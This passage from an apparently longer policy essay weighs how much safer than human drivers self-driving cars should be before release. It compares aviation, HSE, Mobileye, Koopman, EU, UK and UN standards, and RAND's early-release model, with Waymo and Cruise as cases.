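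A hot spot can still be worth fixing before anyone has made that comparison. Suppose one illegal pass in 5,000 kills a child. A fleet that makes 50 such passes a year has about a 1% chance of killing one, so its crash record will probably show no such deaths. If the fleet grows a hundredfold without a repair, it will kill an average of one child a year.

A robotaxi's crash statistics omit some collisions, just as they omit blocked fire engines. A robotaxi may brake for no reason and make two cars behind it collide, but Waymo excludes crashes that don't touch its vehicle from the comparison to match police records. Koopman's guide lists causing such crashes among the ways robotaxis can export risk to others. Unnecessary braking doesn't seem to cause many collisions with the robotaxis themselves, since *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that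 other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones.

### Several conditions instead of one number

Koopman thinks giving some deaths more weight is the wrong way to fix the average. An analyst might, for example, count a pedestrian's death as two and a child's as more. But under any set of weights, a large gain for one group can outweigh a loss for another. Koopman asks how many fire trucks a robotaxi could block if a rich passenger in a hurry were willing to pay.

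He proposes instead to set a threshold for each kind of safety and require a system to meet them all. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means looking for a solution that is good enough in every required respect rather than the best by one measure. Koopman's conditions include:

- no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles
- an ability to avoid crashes like that of a competent commercial driver
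- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to traffic law, except where a reasonable driver would depart from it
- no behavior that would count as negligence in a person

Most of these conditions require the car to be about as good as a decent human driver. Once a fleet meets the condition on overall harm, Koopman would not delay its release to reduce that harm further. His proposal could therefore allow a car that is only slightly safer than people, but it would rule out one that was ten times safer if it ran red lights in school zones.

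The objection is that each added condition could keep a life-saving system off the road. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* reprints a statement by Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, who complains of the same double standard that Slotkin does. A good system with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of six conditions would have only a 53% chance of meeting them all. In Koopman's own example, a ban on the cars would cause 30,000 additional deaths a year.

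His example makes the choice look harder than it usually is. The cars kill only in school zones, so a regulator could keep them out of school zones until engineers had stopped them running red lights, and let them drive everywhere else. When a system fails a condition, the regulator need not ban it if limiting its operating conditions is enough. Waymo's suspension in San Antonio was a limit of this kind. Such limits work less well when the problem is how the cars respond to school buses or fire engines, which can be on almost any street. The regulator may then have to either set a deadline for the repair or halt the service, and should give heavy weight to the number of lives the fleet saves in the meantime.

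The condition on identifiable groups needs the most care. Suppose a regulator checks 20 groups separately, with a test that wrongly shows an increase in risk 5% of the time. Even if none of the groups is worse off, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to be. Critics could also keep dividing road users into new groups until they found one that had done badly by chance. The regulator should therefore name the groups before looking at the data, and choose those with a particular reason for concern, such as children near schools, pedestrians in the dark and people working in the road.

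## Setting the required failure rate

A regulator can start from a human baseline but still has to choose the required rate. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, US roads in 2025 had about 330 deaths per billion hours of driving. A regulator could require automated cars to match that rate, or to beat it by a factor of 10 or 1,000, and people have seriously proposed all three. Aviation and heavy industry have set such limits for decades, but people who borrow their numbers often leave out the reasoning behind them, which is important here.

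### One catastrophe in a billion flight hours

The best-known reliability target comes from aviation, where any failure condition that could destroy an airliner must have an average probability of no more than one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this limit to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

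That limit applied to all the systems together, so nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every one of them. To make the work manageable, the officials assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

limit per failure condition = accident rate × share due to systems ÷ number of failure conditions

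= 10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

Regulators assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily", according to *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a catastrophe every million hours, which was the accident rate from all causes when the officials began their work.

The limit of one in a billion (10^-9) is based on parity with the past, though it sounds far stricter. The JAA argued that systems in new aircraft should not cause serious accidents more often than systems in existing ones. Dividing by 100 spreads that allowance over many failure conditions but leaves the total unchanged. If a regulator applied the same method to driving, and treated every road death as a failure of the driver, an automated car with 100 potentially fatal failure conditions would be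 allowed 3.3 deaths per billion hours from each. The fleet as a whole would then be as deadly as human drivers. Applying the 10^-9 limit to an entire vehicle would make aviation's rule a hundred times stricter.

The FAA also warns engineers not to rely on the number alone. The number isn't a target accident rate, and it comes with a rule that no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail and show that the aircraft can still land. They usually do this with backups, which, like the paired AI models discussed earlier, help much less if they tend to fail together.

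For self-driving cars, the rule about single failures may be more useful than the numerical limit. It would require a company to assume that its software will sooner or later misjudge a pedestrian, and to show what else would prevent the collision. In the Tempe crash, the Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented it, but Uber had switched it off.

The 10^-9 limit transfers badly to software. According to the JAA, its methods don't directly apply to programs, because it isn't feasible to count the errors that remain after development and testing. Aviation deals with software mainly by controlling how engineers write and check it. So nobody had measured a failure rate of 10^-9 in a complicated program, and the limit is a poor precedent for software that learned to drive from data.

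### Limits on the risk to one person

Britain's HSE also limits the risk to each individual. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, it sets the limit for members of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year from a risk that others impose on them. For workers, the limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually press for improvements. Between that level and the upper limit, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

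In 2025, 36,640 of the roughly 342 million people in the US died on the roads, an average risk of about 1 in 9,300 a year. HSE doesn't apply this scheme to ordinary traffic, but if it did, that risk would be slightly above the tolerable limit of 1 in 10,000. If automated cars replaced all human drivers, they would need to be only 7% safer than people to meet that limit, but about 107 times safer to reach 1 in a million.

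These are averages, but a limit on individual risk should protect the people most exposed. Someone who spends four times as long in traffic as the average American would need cars more than four times safer to stay within the same limit.

How strict a yearly limit is also depends on how much people use the system. If robotaxis did 1% of US driving, they could kill people about 94 times as often per mile as human drivers do before the average American's risk of being killed by one reached 1 in 10,000 a year. Regulators shouldn't accept that rate, so they should also limit deaths per mile.

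HSE's scheme relies mainly on the duty to reduce risk further. For example, a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would kill 55 people a year at the human death rate. Suppose engineers have three improvements available, each of which would halve the remaining deaths. In this example, the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate, which is HSE's test, if it is more than three times the benefit. The costs are invented, and each death counts as $13 million, as before.

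| Improvement | Deaths prevented a year | Value a year | Cost a year | Cost ÷ value | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors for night driving | 27.5 | $358 million | $200 million | 0.6 | Yes |
| Backup braking system | 13.8 | $179 million | $300 million | 1.7 | Yes |
| Slower driving past parked cars | 6.9 | $89 million | $600 million | 6.7 | No |

The company must make the top two improvements, which leaves the fleet with a quarter of the human death rate. That rate follows from the prices of the improvements, not from a target chosen in advance. If slower driving cost less than about $268 million, the duty would require that too, and the fleet would have an eighth of the human death rate.

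This is the most defensible way to decide how much safety to demand beyond a basic limit, because the money goes where it saves lives. But it is awkward to enforce, because the regulator depends on the company for most of the cost figures and the company has an incentive to exaggerate them. The regulator also cannot use it to announce a required failure rate years ahead, which engineers would like to have when they start designing a car.

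### A thousand times safer

A standard is much easier to announce as a multiple of human performance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed one of the largest multiples, a thousand, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They estimated that human driving causes one death per million hours and considered it "reasonable to assume" that society would accept machines only at one death per billion hours.

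The demand for a thousandfold reduction depends entirely on that assumption about society. The only support for the assumption is a footnote that cites aviation standards and the death rate from air bags, and gives 10^-9 as the probability that a wing will come off an aircraft in mid-air.

Aviation doesn't support the assumption. As shown above, 10^-9 is the allowance for one failure condition, and the allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together is a hundred times as high. The wing is also an odd example, because manufacturers prove structural strength under separate rules, where the 10^-9 limit doesn't apply. A car crash that kills one person also looks more like a "hazardous" failure than a "catastrophic" one. The JAA reserves "catastrophic" for failures that prevent safe flight and landing. A failure that kills or seriously injures only a small number of occupants is "hazardous",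 and the usual limit for those is 10^-7.

Air bags are a better precedent, since people do react badly when a safety device kills somebody. But an air bag is added to a car that a person is already driving, so any deaths it causes are new, and its makers must weigh them against the lives it saves. Most deaths caused by automated drivers would instead replace deaths that human drivers would have caused.

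The surveys discussed earlier don't support the assumption either, since even the risk that researchers called broadly acceptable was only about a hundred times lower than the risk from current traffic.

The starting figure of one death per million hours is also too high, at least for the United States. At the 2025 death rate per mile, Americans would have to average 91 mph to reach it. A more realistic figure is 330 deaths per billion hours, so meeting Mobileye's target would require a 330-fold reduction. If automated cars did all US driving and met the target, they would kill about 110 people a year, which is how many now die on US roads in a little over a day.

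A car that shares the road with human drivers probably couldn't meet that target, whatever its makers did. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a car so hemmed in by others that it can't escape if one of them swerves into it. If crashes that no automated driver could avoid account for just 1% of the present death rate, no automated car can be more than 100 times safer than people until those other drivers have left the road. The target makes sense only as a limit on deaths that the automated car *causes*, and the paper's formal model is likewise meant to produce a car that never causes a crash but may still be caught up in one. A regulator who adopted the target would therefore have to assign blame for every death before counting it.

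The Mobileye team use their strict target to show that a company would need to drive some 30 billion miles to prove its car safe, and they offer their formal model as the solution. The model may be useful, and a billion-hour target would be impractical to confirm by driving. But with a less extreme target, road evidence would play a larger part.

### Ten to a hundred times safer, as a safety factor

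Koopman also proposes large multiples, but for a different reason. He suggests that a company should design an automated car to be at least 10 times safer than human drivers, and perhaps 100 times, because nobody can predict its failure rate accurately before release. His multiple is a safety factor, which sets the design target above the actual requirement to allow for uncertainty. A factor of 2 is common in well-understood branches of engineering; for example, a builder who expects a floor to carry ten tons designs it to carry twenty.

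The size of the factor should depend on how wrong the predictions are likely to be. Suppose engineers' predictions of the failure rate are typically off by a factor of u in either direction. (More exactly, the logarithm of the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of log u.) For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the required rate, the predicted rate must be lower by a factor of

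k = u^1.645

| Predictions typically off by a factor of | Safety factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 44 |
| 16 | 96 |

So a factor of 10 is about right for predictions that are typically off by a factor of 4, which doesn't seem pessimistic for a new kind of driver on unfamiliar roads. A factor of 100 suits predictions that are typically off by a factor of 16. These figures assume engineers are too optimistic as often as they are too pessimistic. If they tend to be three times too optimistic, k must be three times as large. Koopman thinks most engineers lean toward optimism.

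The same formula shows how quickly the factor should fall as data accumulate. With roughly 182 injury crashes, chance leaves Waymo's past injury rate uncertain by only about 7%, so a factor of 1.2 would be ample for that kind of harm on the same roads, though it would not cover disputes over the baseline. With only two fatal crashes, the upper end of the range for the true fatal crash rate is nearly 30 times the lower end. A regulator who wants a margin for uncertainty should therefore make it much larger for deaths than for injuries.

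Koopman's larger number is a design target of 100 times safer than a human driver. A team that designs for this expects to lose a factor of 10 to prediction errors and unlucky conditions, which leaves a car that is 10 times safer. The remaining margin is there partly because people overrate their own driving and read about every robotaxi crash, and partly because the company could face an enormous lawsuit over a defect that its whole fleet shares. These are good reasons for a company to aim high, but most of them are not reasons for a regulator to forbid anything less, because a manufacturer can protect its reputation at its own expense.

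Such a design target is stricter than the required rate because it includes a margin for error. If a company designs a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers and it turns out to be 12 times safer, nobody should take it off the road, since the margin is there to cover that shortfall. Koopman's conditions for release, described earlier, require no more harm overall than comparable human driving.

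Software also makes it harder to build in the margin. Engineers can roughly double the load a structure will carry by using twice as much steel, but adding code to a program will probably add defects in proportion. A company can still gain some margin by having its cars drive more slowly, leave longer gaps or stay out of heavy rain, but each of these makes the service less useful.

### One baseline, nine required rates

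The table below applies each method to the same baseline, 330 deaths per billion hours of US driving in 2025. The third column shows how many people would die per year at each rate if automated cars did all US driving. The European Union's indicative figure comes from a regulation discussed below.

| Method | Deaths per billion hours | US deaths a year | Times safer than drivers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
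| Parity with the average driver | 330 | 36,600 | 1 |
| Aviation's method (100 failure conditions at 3.3 each) | 330 | 36,600 | 1 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 309 | 34,200 | 1.07 |
| EU's indicative figure | 100 | 11,100 | 3.3 |
| HSE's duty to reduce risk, with the invented costs above | 83 | 9,200 | 4 |
| Koopman's lower design target | 33 | 3,700 | 10 |
| Koopman's higher design target | 3.3 | 370 | 100 |
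| HSE's broadly acceptable risk | 3.1 | 340 | 107 |
| Mobileye's target | 1 | 110 | 330 |

The strictest rate is 330 times lower than the most lenient, but much of that spread exists because the rates serve different purposes. The top three rows show the most harm a regulator would tolerate. Koopman's rows are targets for engineers. HSE's broadly acceptable risk is the level at which a regulator can stop asking for improvements. Only Mobileye claims that the public would require a rate this low before accepting the technology, and its figure has the weakest support.

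A regulator can therefore combine several of them. Suppose a company predicts that its new robotaxi will cause 33 deaths per billion hours, and its predictions are typically off by a factor of 4. The regulator could allow the car on the road with about 95% confidence that it will be no deadlier than human drivers. If later experience shows that the true rate is 200, the car is still safer than the drivers it replaced and can stay, but the company must make every improvement whose cost is in reasonable proportion to the lives it would save. If the true rate is 400, the company must take the car off the road or restrict it to conditions in which it does better.

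### Unreasonable risk and the balance of risks

The law mostly avoids numbers like these. It relies instead on two ideas, a positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk.

Germany's ethics commission on automated and connected driving, appointed by the transport ministry, made the better-than-human standard well known in 2017. It concluded that officials should not license automated systems unless they promise at least a reduction in harm compared with human driving. If they meet that condition, the commission added, risks that no available technology can remove should not prevent their introduction. The commission named no margin, so a car shown to be 1% safer would pass.

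A positive risk balance compares totals, while the absence of unreasonable risk usually involves a judgement about each hazard, so a system can meet one standard and fail the other. Koopman's imaginary fleet that kills only children in school zones has a positive balance but an obviously unreasonable risk. His imaginary city of cars that drive like 18-year-olds has no particular defect to object to, but its balance is negative.

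Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, examined how regulators use these words. They found that engineers usually take "safe" to mean that the remaining risk is tolerable, while lawyers and the public may take it to mean that no risk remains. A law that uses the second meaning could leave developers unsure what they have to prove, or keep automated cars off the road altogether. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain, but someone still has to decide how much, and lawmakers have done this in different ways.

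### An indicative number in Europe

The European Union comes closest to setting a number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in fixed areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition makes the absence of unreasonable risk close to a positive risk balance. On a literal reading, the risk from Koopman's school-zone fleet would not be unreasonable, since overall deaths fall by three-quarters, although the fleet would fail other parts of the regulation.

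A footnote gives 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or 100 per billion hours, as an overall limit that manufacturers could use when they bring a system to market. The European Commission derived this from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. The JRC, the Commission's research service, stresses in its guidance that the figure is only an example, and that the accident data don't reflect how well competent and careful people drive, which manufacturers are supposed to take into account where they have the information. So the figure may be too lenient for some services.

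Because the figure is per hour, it allows faster vehicles fewer deaths per mile. A shuttle that averages 10 mph could meet it while killing one person per 100 million miles, which is nearly the average US rate for all traffic. A truck that averages 50 mph could kill only one per 500 million miles.

The regulation sets much more definite requirements for particular situations. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) in town or on a country road must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. An inspector can test such rules on a track in an afternoon, but each rule covers only a limited range of conditions. Uber's car was travelling at 44 mph (about 71 km/h) when it detected Elaine Herzberg, so this rule would not have covered it. The regulation therefore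 also needs a general requirement for the risk from situations that no specific rule covers.

Until recently the EU also limited harm more simply, by capping the number of vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle, and begins to lift it with automated parking. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day and just met the indicative figure, they would kill about one person every two years. A small fleet can't do much damage even if the manufacturer's safety argument is wrong, so a cap is a sensible addition to a standard that nobody can yet verify. The amendment left the indicative figure and the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged.

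### Careful drivers in Britain and at the United Nations

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make roads in Great Britain safer. The Act doesn't set a failure rate. The government has been aiming to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

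The "careful and competent driver" is a legal concept, and no agency records how often such drivers crash. Read strictly, the requirement could be much tougher than matching the average driver. In the invented figures used earlier, sober drivers had 29% fewer injury crashes per mile than drivers in general, so a car would have to be 1.4 times as safe as the average driver to match them. Careful and competent drivers presumably crash even less often than sober ones, but nobody knows by how much.

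In June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), voted for the first worldwide rules on driverless cars, which use the same comparison. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States among the supporters.

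They do this mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules contain no single performance figure that every system must reach. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

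The comparison with a careful driver still needs a method. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that each manufacturer explain how it has interpreted and applied the idea. One approach is to model a reference driver with a fixed reaction time and braking force, and check whether the car avoids every crash that the model would avoid. Another is to describe how a careful person behaves, such as slowing down near a school, and check that the car does the same. A car could do well on one check and badly on the other. For example, a car with fast reactions might handle every emergency better than the reference driver, but get into emergencies that a careful person would have seen coming.

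Part of this framework is not yet binding. The vote covered a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China write into their own law, and a separate UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the UN regulation on July 28. It counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the notice, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

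### The United States and Waymo's own criteria

The United States has no federal rule on how well an automated system must drive, though NHTSA is working on the first national performance standards. Manufacturers now certify their own vehicles against existing safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and air bags and assume a human driver. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that the American delegate called the UN work useful for industry and consumers and announced that the United States would publish the draft for public comment. If NHTSA follows the UN draft, the first American standard will require a safety case instead of a failure rate.

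| Source | Compares the system with | Number for overall risk | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | Human driving | None | Advisory |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Careful and competent drivers | None | Passed, not fully in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manual driving in comparable services | 10^-7 deaths per hour, as an example | In force |
| UN rules | Competent and careful drivers | None | Adopted in June, partly pending |
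| US federal rules | Nothing yet | None | NHTSA at work on standards |

Without a required failure rate from the government, a company has to decide for itself when its software is ready. Favaro and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release. Under these criteria, a release must meet several separate conditions to count as free of unreasonable risk. Reviewers consider the expected number and severity of collisions, cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behavior around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the cars get stuck. A good average can't make up for a serious failure on any one condition, which is close to what Koopman recommends. Outsiders can learn from the criteria what Waymo examines, but not how low each rate has to be before Waymo approves a release.

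There are good reasons to leave the required failure rate open to argument rather than fix it in law. Human death rates change from year to year and differ severalfold between roads, so a fixed figure could soon be wrong, and a figure for one kind of service may make no sense for another. A fixed figure also gives companies a reason to stop improving once they reach it. The JRC suggests that manufacturers tighten their own criteria over time, which would be harder to expect if the law already defined what was sufficient.

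But when every manufacturer picks its own measure, one company can count deaths per hour while its rival counts collisions per mile, and officials can't easily tell which car is more dangerous. A company may also favor the measure that makes its system look safest. Regulators could avoid much of this without writing a permanent figure into law. Every year, they could publish a baseline for each type of service, and they could require each safety case to state the failure rate the company predicts, how uncertain that prediction is, and the failure rate at which the company would withdraw the car. The company would still have to argue that its predicted rate was low enough, but everyone could see that rate and hold the company to it.

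## Weighing a strict standard against the harm of delay

A stricter standard usually delays release, because engineers need more time to meet it. Meanwhile people go on driving, and some die in crashes that an imperfect automated car would have avoided. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quotes Mark Rosekind, who asked in 2016, when he was head of NHTSA, how many lives the country might lose while it waited for perfect cars.

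Two researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, gave the best-known answer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that estimates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. The user has to supply the assumptions:

- how much people would drive without automated cars, and how much safer ordinary cars will become
- how quickly automated cars spread, and how much extra travel they cause
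- how safe they are at first and later
- whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold

In a companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 scenarios to compare releasing the cars when they are 10%, 75% or 90% better than the average human driver. Releasing them at 10% saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all scenarios over 15 years, and in every scenario over 30 years.

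Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. The passages it quotes from the report give higher figures: earlier introduction can save up to hundreds of thousands of lives in the short term and, in many cases, more than half a million in the long term. In the long run, waiting at best saved about as many lives as early introduction, and only if cars improved quickly without being widely used, which the researchers thought implausible.

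### Where the extra lives come from

RAND compares two scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy automated cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90% safer, and by 2060 they cover 80% of all miles. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, so the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years instead of 40. By 2070, early release has saved 1.1 million lives, and late release has saved 580,000.

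The calculation for each year is

lives saved = deaths without automated cars × their share of miles × reduction in death rate

A rough calculation shows which assumptions produce the gap. Suppose adoption and improvement proceed at constant rates, and annual road deaths would otherwise stay the same. The last column gives the lives saved by 2070 as a multiple of one year's road deaths.

| Release | When cars are 90% better | When they cover 80% of miles | Lives saved, in years of road deaths |
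|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, at 10% better | 2035 | 2060 | 21.0 |
| 2035, at 90% better | 2035 | 2065 | 14.4 |
| 2040, at 90% better | 2040 | 2070 | 10.8 |
| 2020, at 10% better, with no later improvement | Never | 2060 | 2.4 |

Release in 2020 saves 1.9 times as many lives as release in 2040, which matches RAND's ratio. Only about a seventh of the difference comes from lives saved before 2035, while the early cars are still improving. About half comes from the early cars already covering 30% of miles when they become very safe. The remaining third comes from assuming that engineers need five more years to reach 90% if the public isn't using the cars.

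The case for early release therefore depends much less on the first 10% than on what happens afterwards. If the early cars never improved, waiting until 2040 would save more than four times as many lives. Improvement could be limited if companies couldn't upgrade the cars they had sold, or if a lenient standard let them stop trying. Waiting until 2035 would match early release only if the cars then took over 80% of driving within about 12 years.

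The result that early release won in all 500 scenarios is easy to misread as near-certainty. It means that waiting loses under every combination of assumptions the researchers tried, and the scenarios can't have included a case as extreme as the last row of the table, because waiting would have won it. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative" in HealthDay's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017). That is fair as a comment on the forecasts, though the model is still useful for finding out which assumptions matter. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

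### What a backlash would cost

The model's inputs don't include the chance that a crash leads to a ban. Suppose automated cars could immediately take over driving that now kills 8,000 people a year. A version 10% better than human drivers is ready today, and one 90% better will be ready in five years. Releasing the first version saves 800 lives a year, or 4,000 before the better one arrives. But if an early failure takes the cars off the road and delays the better version by one year, 7,200 people die whom that version would have saved.

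| After release at 10% better | Lives saved compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| The better version arrives on time | +4,000 |
| Experience brings it forward by a year | +10,400 |
| A failure after five years delays it by a year | −3,200 |
| A failure after one year ends the service and delays it by a year | −6,400 |
| A failure after one year ends the service and delays it by three years | −20,800 |

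One month of the better version would save 600 lives, and one month of the first version about 67. Whether early release saves lives overall therefore depends mainly on whether it brings the better version forward or delays it. If the better version will arrive on time unless there is a failure in the first year, and such a failure would delay it by a year, early release saves lives on average when the chance of failure is below 38%. If the delay would be three years, the chance must be below 16%.

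The better version would still kill 800 people a year and could still provoke a backlash, so a regulator should count only the part of the backlash risk that a stricter standard would prevent.

Kalra and Groves took the danger of a backlash seriously. Kalra told RAND that a major one could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold was probably "somewhere in between" barely better than average and nearly perfect.

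### Cruise after October 2023

The Cruise case is the best American evidence on how far a backlash spreads. On October 24, 2023, three weeks after Cruise failed to tell state officials that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's driverless permits. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. The department had found the cars unsafe for public operation, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, but Cruise could still test them with a safety driver.

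Mathews (2024) recalls that General Motors executives insisted for more than a year that its Cruise robotaxis would soon be back. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis because of the time and resources needed to expand. IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* reports that GM also mentioned growing competition, and puts the company's spending on Cruise since 2016 at nearly $10 billion.

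The backlash ended Cruise's robotaxi business but didn't stop its main rival, Waymo. Waymo's paid rides increased tenfold between May 2024, seven months after California suspended Cruise, and March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. In September 2026, Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California alone. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calls this its busiest month there.

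A failure like Cruise's might therefore delay the better version by much less than a year. The evidence is limited, because GM gave commercial reasons for leaving and nobody knows how fast the technology would have improved with Cruise still competing. China reacted more broadly to the Wuhan stoppage, freezing new licences for every company. The harm from a backlash depends partly on whether officials punish one company or the whole industry, and they can be more selective if they have separate safety records for each company.

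### Learning with a small fleet

Groves told HealthDay that nearly perfect cars may be "extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". *The Enemy of Good* relies on this claim when it dismisses the idea that waiting could do as well. The claim is plausible because, as *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* points out, most surprises occur on public roads.

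But Waymo seems to have learned most of what it needed with a small fleet. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars in Waymo's ten largest service areas. The fleet drives about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That is roughly 0.006% of US driving. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers in data through 2024, when the fleet was even smaller.

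If that figure is right, Waymo was already between the 75% and 90% thresholds, at least for injuries, without widespread deployment. Kalra and Groves had considered such rapid improvement implausible. The comparison is inexact because their scenarios are about cars sold and used across the country, while Waymo runs taxis in selected cities with little snow. Waymo's record is a reason to doubt that a company needs mass release to learn, but since Waymo still needed millions of miles among the public, it doesn't suggest that a company can learn everything on a test track.

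El Español, relying on Waymo's own figures, reports that the company's advantage has held steady as the service has grown. That suggests growth hasn't made the cars worse, but it doesn't show that growth makes them better. Waiting would still do harm even if a small fleet learned quickly. In the rough calculation above, reaching 90% by 2035 without public use still saves a third fewer lives than early release, because adoption starts 15 years later.

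### When a 10% advantage is too small

A regulator can't confirm a 10% advantage before release, because the necessary test driving would take far too long. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that there was no accepted method for measuring when a car reached their threshold. In practice, a policy of releasing cars when they are 10% better than human drivers means releasing them when they are *estimated* to be 10% better, and some of the cars that pass will be worse than human drivers.

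The model includes extra travel because even a real 10% safety advantage per mile disappears if the cars drive 11% more, by the formula given earlier. Suppose a robotaxi drives two miles for each mile with a passenger, as Waymo's roughly do in California, and replaces a private car that drives only the trip itself. If the robotaxi is 10% safer per mile, it will cause 80% more deaths per trip. If it is 82% safer per mile, it will cause 64% fewer. Robotaxis compare better with ordinary taxis, which also drive empty between customers. But a threshold that makes sense for cars people own could be far too low for robotaxis.

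### Risk now for benefit later

Early release exposes people to risk today partly to benefit those who will travel in better cars later. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* uses an extreme example, asking whether it would be reasonable for 100 people to die in testing if the finished cars then saved a million. Streetsblog criticizes how readily people place their hopes in cars that may someday save more lives.

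The seriousness of the objection depends on whether the first cars are better or worse than human drivers. If they are 10% better and the benefit is widely shared, the people exposed to them are already safer on average, so nobody has to be sacrificed for future safety. But some of the 7,200 people who still die each year in the example would have survived among human drivers. The comment published by Stanford CIS calls this clearly bad, even when total deaths fall. It also reports that when the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith put a similar dilemma to audiences, they were largely unconcerned as long as more people were saved than killed.

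The audiences seem right about cases where everyone's risk falls. A new traffic light also changes who dies, and nobody thinks that is a reason to leave a junction dangerous. The objection is much stronger when an identifiable group becomes less safe, as cyclists do in an example from *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020).

Releasing cars that are *worse* than human drivers needs a different defense. Suppose the first version is 10% worse, but using it for two years would bring the 90% better version forward by a year. Releasing it would cause 1,600 additional deaths and prevent 7,200. The total favors release, but the people on the road in those two years would face a higher risk without agreeing to it, and some would die before the better cars arrived.

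Kalra and Groves don't defend that trade, since all three of their policies start with cars that are better than people. Koopman's conditions also rule it out, though he accepts that meeting all of them may save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" at first, with further improvement to follow. A sensible rule would require a credible prediction that the cars will be as safe as human drivers before a company carries the public without a driver, and would keep weaker versions in tests with trained safety drivers. Those drivers have to watch the road, which Uber's operator in Tempe was not doing.

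### Starting with a few cars

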